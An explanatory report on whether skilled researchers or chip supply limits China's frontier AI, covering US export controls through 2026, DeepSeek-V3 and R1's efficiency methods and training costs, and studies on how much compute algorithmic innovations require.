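# Whether researchers or computing power limits a rival state's frontier AI

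## Researchers, chips and the idea of a binding constraint

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow the Chinese companies by restricting sales of advanced chips through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services to a foreign country or require a license for it. Those controls act mainly on hardware. Chinese laboratories also depend on skilled researchers, some of whom studied or worked abroad, and a government that wanted to slow China could also try to hire those researchers away or keep its own experts' knowledge at home. If a rival state cannot buy the best chips, does it still matter where its researchers go and what they know?

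### How a laboratory builds a frontier model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing power available for AI, measured by the number and quality of chips or by the operations they perform. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. All three inputs depend on people, who collect and clean the data, invent the algorithms, write the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and decide what to try next.

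Developers use compute at three points. The first comes well before the model exists, when researchers test their ideas on small models. To test a change to the network's design, a team trains one small model with the change and one without, then repeats the comparison at a few larger sizes to see whether any advantage holds. Many proposed changes fail. The chip time used for this testing is called experiment compute.

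During the training run that follows, the network processes an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Laboratories measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Further rounds of training, for instance on human feedback, add to the total. The model then needs chips for as long as people use it, because every answer takes chip time, and a popular product keeps many copies running at once.

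The same chips can often do all of these jobs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock has to divide it among them. Chips that are processing customers' requests are not available for experiments, and a researcher without chips to test a promising idea cannot find out whether it works.

Better methods save chips by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This reduction is called an algorithmic efficiency gain. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors had a new idea, but they worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

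### What a binding constraint is

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of it helps and adding more of the others helps little. In a bakery where each baker can shape 20 loaves an hour and each oven can bake 40, five bakers with one oven produce 40 loaves an hour, and a sixth baker would not increase output. A second oven doubles output to 80. A third raises it only to 100, the most five bakers can shape, so bakers become the binding constraint. Which input binds depends on how much of each the shop already has.

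Skill can partly make up for a shortage of equipment. Suppose ovens are a bakery's bottleneck, and one baker works out how to fit 60 loaves into an oven built for 40. A competitor who hired that baker away would still hurt the bakery, because the baker's skill was partly replacing a missing oven. Economists call the ease with which one input replaces another the elasticity of substitution, and much of the dispute over researchers and chips is about how large it is.

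The answer also depends on the goal. A state that wants to reach the frontier first needs unpublished methods, enough compute to try many ideas that fail, and then enough for the largest training runs. Matching the leader a year later is easier, because by then others have published some of the methods or at least shown what is possible, and efficiency gains have reduced the compute needed. The follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Wide deployment consists mostly of serving users, so a country could match the best model in the world and still lack the chips to run it for its companies and its army. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, treats this spread through the economy as a separate contest, in which smaller models on less powerful chips can do well.

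A country's total stock of AI chips is a better guide to whether it can serve hundreds of millions of users than to whether it can train a frontier model. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. He argued that these totals are misleading because China needs only to gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. The leading American training runs of the time used about 100,000 chips, which a country with several million could assemble.

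### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term trend toward tighter control since then, though the tightening has not been steady.

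Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, first responded with versions that fell just under the limits, the A800 and H800. By Harithas's figures, Chinese firms acquired about 790,000 of these before BIS banned them in October 2023. Nvidia then offered China a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, which halted sales, but it relented in July. BIS had also issued a much broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule would have set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS announced in May that it would not enforce it.

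The largest reversal concerned the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20 according to Tang and Tran (2026) in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and on 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume of equivalent sales to American users. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would let Chinese buyers buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the comparable output expected from Chinese factories that year.

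Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that exports of H200 chips to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales of licensed chips then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

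Two days after that announcement, on 19 November 2026, a new rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, without importing them. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that such centers supplied roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

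The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that by early December the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, but had not decided how much because they did not yet know how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Chinese factories could not meet existing demand.

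### China's own limits on foreign chips

Beijing has also kept Nvidia chips out. Tang and Tran describe reports from early 2026 that Chinese regulators approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and cautioned firms against foreign chips unless strictly necessary. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all. The government wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. The first case-by-case approvals followed in August, but most of each company's US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

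*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes unnamed people who said that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure calls for some caution, because that many chips would have cost around $20 billion at the prices of a year earlier. That is many times what Nvidia reported for licensed sales to China that quarter, although other buyers may have brought some of the chips to Hong Kong.

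Beijing is turning chips away, reportedly because it does not want to depend on American technology and will accept less computing power now to secure a market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Chinese companies are nonetheless short of chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Part of the shortage is Beijing's own choice, since it could let in more H200s whenever it liked.

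### Why chips became the lever

Sastry and colleagues explain why chips appeal to policymakers. Large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Engineers can measure a chip's performance, so regulators can write a numerical limit into a rule. Very few companies make these chips. According to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

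Knowledge is harder to control than chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm at almost no cost, a researcher can teach a method to twenty colleagues without losing it, and officials can't set a quota on skill because it has no unit. But the easiest input to control isn't necessarily the scarcest, so a government that restricts chips because it can count them could still miss the input that limits its rival.

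### The case for people and the case for chips

The argument for aiming policy at researchers starts from the weaknesses of chip controls. Chatham House notes that smugglers and middlemen get around the controls, and that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design as well as more hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models the next section examines. Researchers are the source of those improvements. Some of what they know is tacit knowledge, skill gained by practice that is hard to write down and usually moves with the person who has it. A shortage of chips makes these researchers more valuable, since each chip has to do more. So a state that blocks chip sales but ignores where researchers go may leave its rival able to make up for the missing chips. The Western money that went to Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold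 War is a loose precedent.

Chatham House does not go that far. It recommends adding other controls, such as compute thresholds and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. The weakness of chip controls supports a policy aimed at researchers only if the important gains can come from just a few people and the rival cannot soon train others to replace them.

The opposing argument rests on scale. Harithas estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, and expects that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. "Scale is not just an advantage; it is the game itself," Harithas writes. Better methods do not help the side with fewer chips catch up if the other side can learn the same methods and apply them to more hardware. China is also not obviously short of talent. The American Action Forum counts human capital among China's advantages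 and compute among the few inputs it lacks. If that is right, drawing away some researchers would do little to slow China, because compute would still limit its progress. However, the Forum claims only that the chip controls can slow China, and considers them unlikely to stop it.

Both sides accept that better methods save compute, but they disagree about how much compute it takes to find those methods. If a good team can find them with a few hundred chips, then researchers can substitute for hardware, and an embargo makes it more important where they work. If the important gains appear only when a team can test its ideas at great scale, a chip shortage holds back the researchers too, and gaining or losing one of them makes little difference.

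## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what a small team did with fewer chips

In the winter of 2024–25 DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, released two models close in quality to the best American ones and reported final training costs of under $6 million. Many commentators concluded that good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek also published its methods in unusual detail, but outsiders can't see how much computing power its researchers used to develop them.

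DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with machine learning. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, said in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer had gone from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, a few months before the first US controls, it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the most advanced AI chip. Only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had that many, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In another 2023 interview, Liang said the fund had always wanted to run larger experiments and so bought as much computing power as it could.

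### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, the weights that training adjusts. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 instead uses a design called a mixture of experts. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the network's 61 layers each contain 257 small sub-networks, the "experts". One expert processes every token. A scoring function rates how well each of the other 256 fits the token, and only the eight highest-scoring ones run. V3 therefore uses 37 billion parameters for each token, about one in 18.

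In this design, if the same few experts keep getting the highest scores, the chips that hold them are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's researchers gave each expert a small adjustable number that the model adds to the expert's score only when selecting experts. After every training step, they lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

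Spreading the experts over many chips also means moving data between them. DeepSeek placed each layer's experts on 64 chips in eight servers, so the data for a token often had to travel to another server and back. This was a particular problem on the H800, because Nvidia had slowed that chip's connections to other chips for the Chinese market. The researchers found that moving data took about as long as calculating, so a chip that did one and then the other would spend about half its time waiting.

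They dealt with this partly by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. They also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that works on two batches of text at once, so that a chip can calculate for one while data for the other is in transit. They reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for handling the traffic. As a result, communication added almost nothing to the training time.

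DeepSeek also saved computing time and memory by using shorter numbers. Laboratories commonly trained large models with 16 bits per number. With 8 bits, a chip can in theory calculate twice as fast and the numbers use half the memory, but rounding errors can ruin the training. A few unusually large values cause much of the error, because a scale wide enough to include them leaves little precision for the rest. DeepSeek's researchers divided the numbers into small groups, typically of 128, and gave each group its own scale. They also found that the H800 kept too few digits when it added up long series of 8-bit products, which in one test produced errors of nearly 2 percent. So they moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and kept 16 or 32 bits for the most sensitive parts of the network.

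Before using 8-bit training for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models similar to its earlier releases. Each was trained on about a trillion tokens, and the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit run. A trillion tokens is about a fifteenth of V3's training data, so the tests themselves used substantial compute.

V3 also needs much less memory when it answers users. A Transformer uses all the earlier tokens to produce the next one, and it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating them. For long texts, this store can fill a chip's memory. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version with only 576 numbers and reconstructs the keys and values from it. One chip can then serve more users or handle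 longer texts.

### R1 and the missing critic

R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3's base model with further training in reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This required problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks.

PPO, a widely used method for this, trains a second network alongside the model, called the critic or value model. The critic estimates how well an answer is likely to turn out, so that training can reward the model for doing better than expected. It is usually about as large as the model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Accurate estimates are also difficult because a long chain of reasoning may contain an early mistake that the model later corrects.

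DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, uses the average score of a group of answers in place of a critic, a model that predicts the expected score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model writes 16 answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones.

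With this method alone, an early version called R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several training stages to make R1. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same test, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. Removing the critic mainly saved resources. In a comparison on a smaller model, PPO did almost as well once the researchers had tuned it carefully, but the tuning also used compute.

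### What the training cost

DeepSeek calculated its costs by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for one H800.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
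| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The main V3 run occupied 2,048 chips for about 54 days. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This design saved less than the 18-fold difference between total and active parameters suggests, because an ordinary network, which uses every parameter for every token, could match V3 with far fewer than 671 billion.

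The R1 figures came out only in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). The $294,000 reported for R1 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, though some headlines presented it as the price of the whole model.

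The combined $5.9 million covers only the runs that produced the released models. The V3 report excludes the cost of earlier research and test runs on network designs, algorithms and data. The R1 figure leaves out the A100 time DeepSeek used to try the reasoning method on a 30-billion-parameter model. V3's last training stage used reasoning examples written by an early model from the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for that stage can hardly include training that model, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000.

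The figures also exclude salaries and hardware purchases. The security-law publication Lawfare calls the V3 sum a marginal cost, meaning what one more run costs a company that already has the chips, the data center and the staff. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is nearly 280 times the cost of the final runs, although the servers were also used for other work.

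### Talent against the controls

V3 attracted little public attention, but R1 attracted a great deal. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about 17 percent of its market value, more than $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Commentators also began to question the export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, also called the efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. If they were right, the United States had restricted the input that Chinese companies could most easily do without.

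The most detailed reply was *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier. He considered V3 a real engineering achievement but not a surprising one. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. He was writing in January 2025, 9 to 12 months after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model of equal quality should by then have been three to four times cheaper to train. Amodei judged V3 weaker than Sonnet, by about as much as halving the training compute would explain. Assuming a full year of progress, the trend therefore implied that V3 would cost about one-eighth as much to train as Sonnet.

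Amodei said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a sixth as much, a smaller reduction than the trend predicted. That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of progress. CSIS uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold a year. At that rate, by the same calculation, V3 should have been about six times cheaper than Sonnet, which is close to what DeepSeek achieved. An older estimate by Amodei's team, 1.68-fold a year, would put V3 well ahead of the trend, but he thought progress had sped up since and noted that the figure left out gains from hardware and engineering.

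V3 was on trend, which weakens the claim that a Chinese breakthrough had made chips unimportant. It doesn't show that the researchers were unimportant, because researchers produce the trend. American companies had usually been the first to reach each new point on it. This time DeepSeek's team was first with a public model, while many companies with more money were not. CSIS, which defends the controls, considers some of the team's methods new to American laboratories as well.

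The claim that the controls directed the team's efforts is also partly true. DualPipe and the four-server limit are most useful on chips with slow connections, and the analyst Ben Thompson took this as evidence that DeepSeek really had trained on H800s. But CSIS objects that American companies also had a strong financial incentive to improve efficiency and were working on it, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with fast computing before any controls existed. Scarcity probably had more influence on which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for than on whether it looked for any.

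Critics also suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs of this, and CSIS found the evidence quite strong because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. This could also explain the ChatGPT answers. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not rule out copying but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the R1 method works without it. It is still unclear whether V3 was trained on such outputs. To the extent that DeepSeek did use them, it benefited from OpenAI's earlier computing work and needed less compute of its own.

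### The chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek had always had good hardware. It got its A100s before the export controls began, and its H800s after the first controls but before they were revised. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed it delivered the H800s used for R1 before they became illegal to export.

That year of legal sales resulted from a mistake in Washington. Government sources told CSIS that the drafters of the October 2022 rule expected China to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, while Nvidia spent several years designing a replacement. They did not know that Nvidia could reduce a finished A100's connection speed by burning out fuses in the chip, without changing its processing power. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix the rule until October 2023. CSIS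 concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects the flaws of that first rule. The ban did not yet cover H800s, so it would be hard to say that a model trained on them overcame it.

The number of chips DeepSeek had is less certain. SemiAnalysis reported 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China, 10,000 H800s, and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal then. Amodei repeats the total but warns that it may be wrong. Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers who wrote about DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, give the same total but describe all the chips as H800s. The difference matters because the H20 is considerably worse for training. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the export controls, which conflicts with SemiAnalysis's report of 10,000 H100s.

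If the total is right, the final V3 run used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's Hopper chips. Amodei guesses that the large American laboratories had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek. The company would then have been well equipped by the standards of 2024. Heim and Huang argue that the controls hadn't yet had time to work, because Chinese companies were still using data centers built before the restrictions. They expected the effect to show when those centers needed replacing and when leading models required 100,000 chips.

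Heim and Huang also suggest that DeepSeek may have needed many chips to develop its efficient methods, since that takes trial and error. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes the same suggestion about the 10,000 A100s. The published record supports this only in part. DeepSeek's researchers ran trillion-token tests of 8-bit training and tried R1's method on a smaller model first. But neither these tests nor the size of the company's stock shows that 1,000 chips would have been too few.

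### Why cheaper methods also help the leader

DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods, and CSIS reports that American companies were using them within weeks. If a method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, and one with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000, so the ratio between them stays at ten to one. At the time, xAI was running a cluster of 200,000 H100s in Tennessee.

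Heim and Huang distinguish two effects of efficiency improvements: an "access effect", in which smaller companies reach a level that only the largest could reach before, and a "performance effect", in which the largest companies use the same improvements to build something better. Both happened after DeepSeek's releases, and which matters more depends on what a government fears. Efficiency spreads dangerous abilities despite export controls, so a government worried about a particular ability has more reason for concern than one worried about losing first place.

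Amodei expected American companies to spend the savings on larger models rather than cut their budgets. He also thought R1's low price was temporary. In his view, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending a million dollars on it could bring large gains, so several companies with a good base model could get similar results. He expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions on that stage.

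The chips also have to serve users, which typically takes 60 to 80 percent of a company's compute, according to Heim and Huang. When millions of people tried DeepSeek's app in January 2025, it had outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. CSIS thinks a lack of chips is a much more likely explanation, though it offers no direct evidence. The compressed attention memory lets each chip serve more people, but demand still seems to have exceeded what the company could handle.

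### Liang Wenfeng on chips and people

Liang had discussed these constraints before the debate began, in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication. In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek*, he says that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds. "Money has never been the problem for us," he says, and the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Defenders of the controls often quote this, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes it to mean that computing power was the company's main obstacle.

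Liang's remark is good evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek, since he was speaking to a Chinese audience half a year before anyone in Washington was arguing about his company. But the question was about financing, so he was comparing chips with money, not with researchers. Earlier in the interview, he had described a shortage closer to skill among Chinese companies generally, saying that Chinese innovation did not lack capital but lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organize "high-density talent".

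Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. In the interview he attributes a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. CSIS explains the difference by the use of H800s instead of H100s, and Heim and Huang describe it as a compute disadvantage, but the reasons Liang gives describe a gap in knowledge. That gap made the chip shortage worse, since at those rates 10,000 chips in China would do the work of 2,500 at a leading foreign laboratory. Liang said his company was trying to close the gap, and researchers who did so would be worth as much as a fourfold increase in chips.

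Liang did not think he needed famous experts for this. He described his staff as mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university. He said nobody on the team behind V2, the model that introduced the compressed attention memory, had come back from overseas. Perhaps the top 50 people in the field were not in China, he said, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". The idea for the attention method came from a young researcher who had been studying how such designs had evolved, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

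This account comes from Liang, who as an employer had reasons to flatter his staff and attract more. If it is broadly right, a foreign government would have gained little by hiring away a few famous Chinese scientists, because the people who mattered were not yet well known and the company was confident that it could find others. Still, Liang saw the team as the part of DeepSeek that competitors could not easily copy. He was willing to publish the methods because the practical knowledge stayed with his colleagues, and he pointed out that even a technology without secrets takes time and money to reproduce.

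### How much did skill replace chips?

A fair test would compare DeepSeek's team with an equally good one that had far fewer chips, and with a weaker one that had as many. Something like the second comparison exists. Four large Chinese technology companies also had more than 10,000 A100s in mid-2022 and had more money than High-Flyer, yet DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to work this close to the frontier. The comparison is rough, because those companies had other uses for their chips and DeepSeek did not have to build products. Still, it suggests that the quality and organization of a team can make a large difference when hardware is similar.

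DeepSeek shows skilled researchers getting much more out of a substantial stock of hardware, not succeeding with very little. It had thousands of chips for its final run and thousands more for research, and Liang said that anyone on the team could use the cluster for a new idea without asking permission. That policy reflects how he managed people, but a laboratory with very few chips could not have adopted it. We can't estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips from this case, because nobody observed how the results would have changed with a tenth as many chips.

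Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Other companies had already shown that such performance was possible, and o1 had done the same for reasoning before R1, so DeepSeek had the easier task of a follower. The V3 report leaves the compute used for experiments out of its costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same team could have found its methods with a few hundred chips or needed runs as large as the trillion-token trials.

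## Experiments on whether efficiency gains come from ideas or from scale

Two studies help show how many chips a team needs to find better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind 36 published innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put older components back into small language models and measured how much compute each newer one had saved. Barnett concludes that chip controls will hardly slow a rival's algorithmic progress, while Gundlach's team thinks limits on compute could slow it substantially. Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates the compute needed to find a method from the compute needed to benefit from it.

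### The compute behind 36 published ideas

Barnett listed the innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods carried over from three earlier models in the same families. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the capacity of the hardware, meaning the operations per second that all the chips could perform together.

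The two measures can differ widely. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop because a few training steps are enough to show that it works, but those steps needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop. Several of these only rearrange the same mathematics, so the result can be checked without training a whole model.

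The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer also took little compute. Together they used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight P100 chips, whose combined capacity was less than a tenth of a single H100's. Eight H100s could repeat the work in a few hours.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations could have been developed with only eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Chinese laboratories have thousands of chips, so Barnett infers that export controls are "unlikely to slow rates of AI algorithmic progress in rival states".

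Computing requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, total FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the increase. If the trends last until 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. That FLOP total is nearly a third of the compute in V3's main training run, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level might slow progress. A laboratory with tens of thousands of chips could still test ideas of this size, but only a few dozen at a time, and only by diverting chips from training and from users.

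The catalogue's most serious omission is failed experiments, because papers report what worked. If researchers abandon nine ideas for each one they publish, and test them all at the same scale, each success takes ten times the published amount of compute. Barnett calls the estimates a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on what they needed, because a team short of chips would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also leaves out later work that confirmed an idea in larger models, which often takes much more compute than the first paper. It covers neither the secret methods of closed laboratories nor post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1.

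Barnett also gives every innovation the same weight, so a trick that saves 5 percent counts as much as the Transformer. The half that Barnett finds could still be developed under a compute cap may therefore account for more or less than half of the progress.

### What a better method is worth at two scales

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new method's performance. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

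The efficiency gain from a new idea can depend on how much compute a team has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one token at a time. They measured each model's prediction error and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. On their fitted curves, a Transformer needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP to bring the remaining error down to 3.4, and an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much. To reach 2.5, a Transformer needs roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and an LSTM needs nearly 10¹⁸, or 29 times as much. A team with about 30 times the compute would therefore gain a factor of 29 from the same invention, rather than 8.

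This happens because the Transformer's error falls faster as training compute, C, grows. The remaining error is proportional to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and to C^−0.067 for the LSTM. At equal error, the Transformer's advantage therefore grows as its own compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

Most earlier estimates ignored this. For the best-known one, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of published language models. They found that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year, or 22,000 in total between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that could account for this total.

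In one experiment, researchers took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The largest gain came from moving the operation that rescales the numbers in each layer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding each token's position cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the schedule that sets the size of the training steps made less than 5 percent difference.

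Multiplying the gains from individual changes overstates their combined effect. For four components that changed after 2017, the product was 3.55, but when the team reverted all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The team attributes the difference to how well the parts of a system suit each other. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T did, so swapping the engine would exaggerate how much the modern one contributes.

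At this scale, everything the team tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs like V3's raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to two changes whose value grows with scale. The larger is the switch to the Transformer, and the other is a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Under the rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a laboratory with a hundred times more compute should have made its model 29 times larger and used only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow by about the same factor, which here is tenfold. Following the older rule wastes little compute in runs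 of the size that OpenAI's researchers had tested, but more in larger ones.

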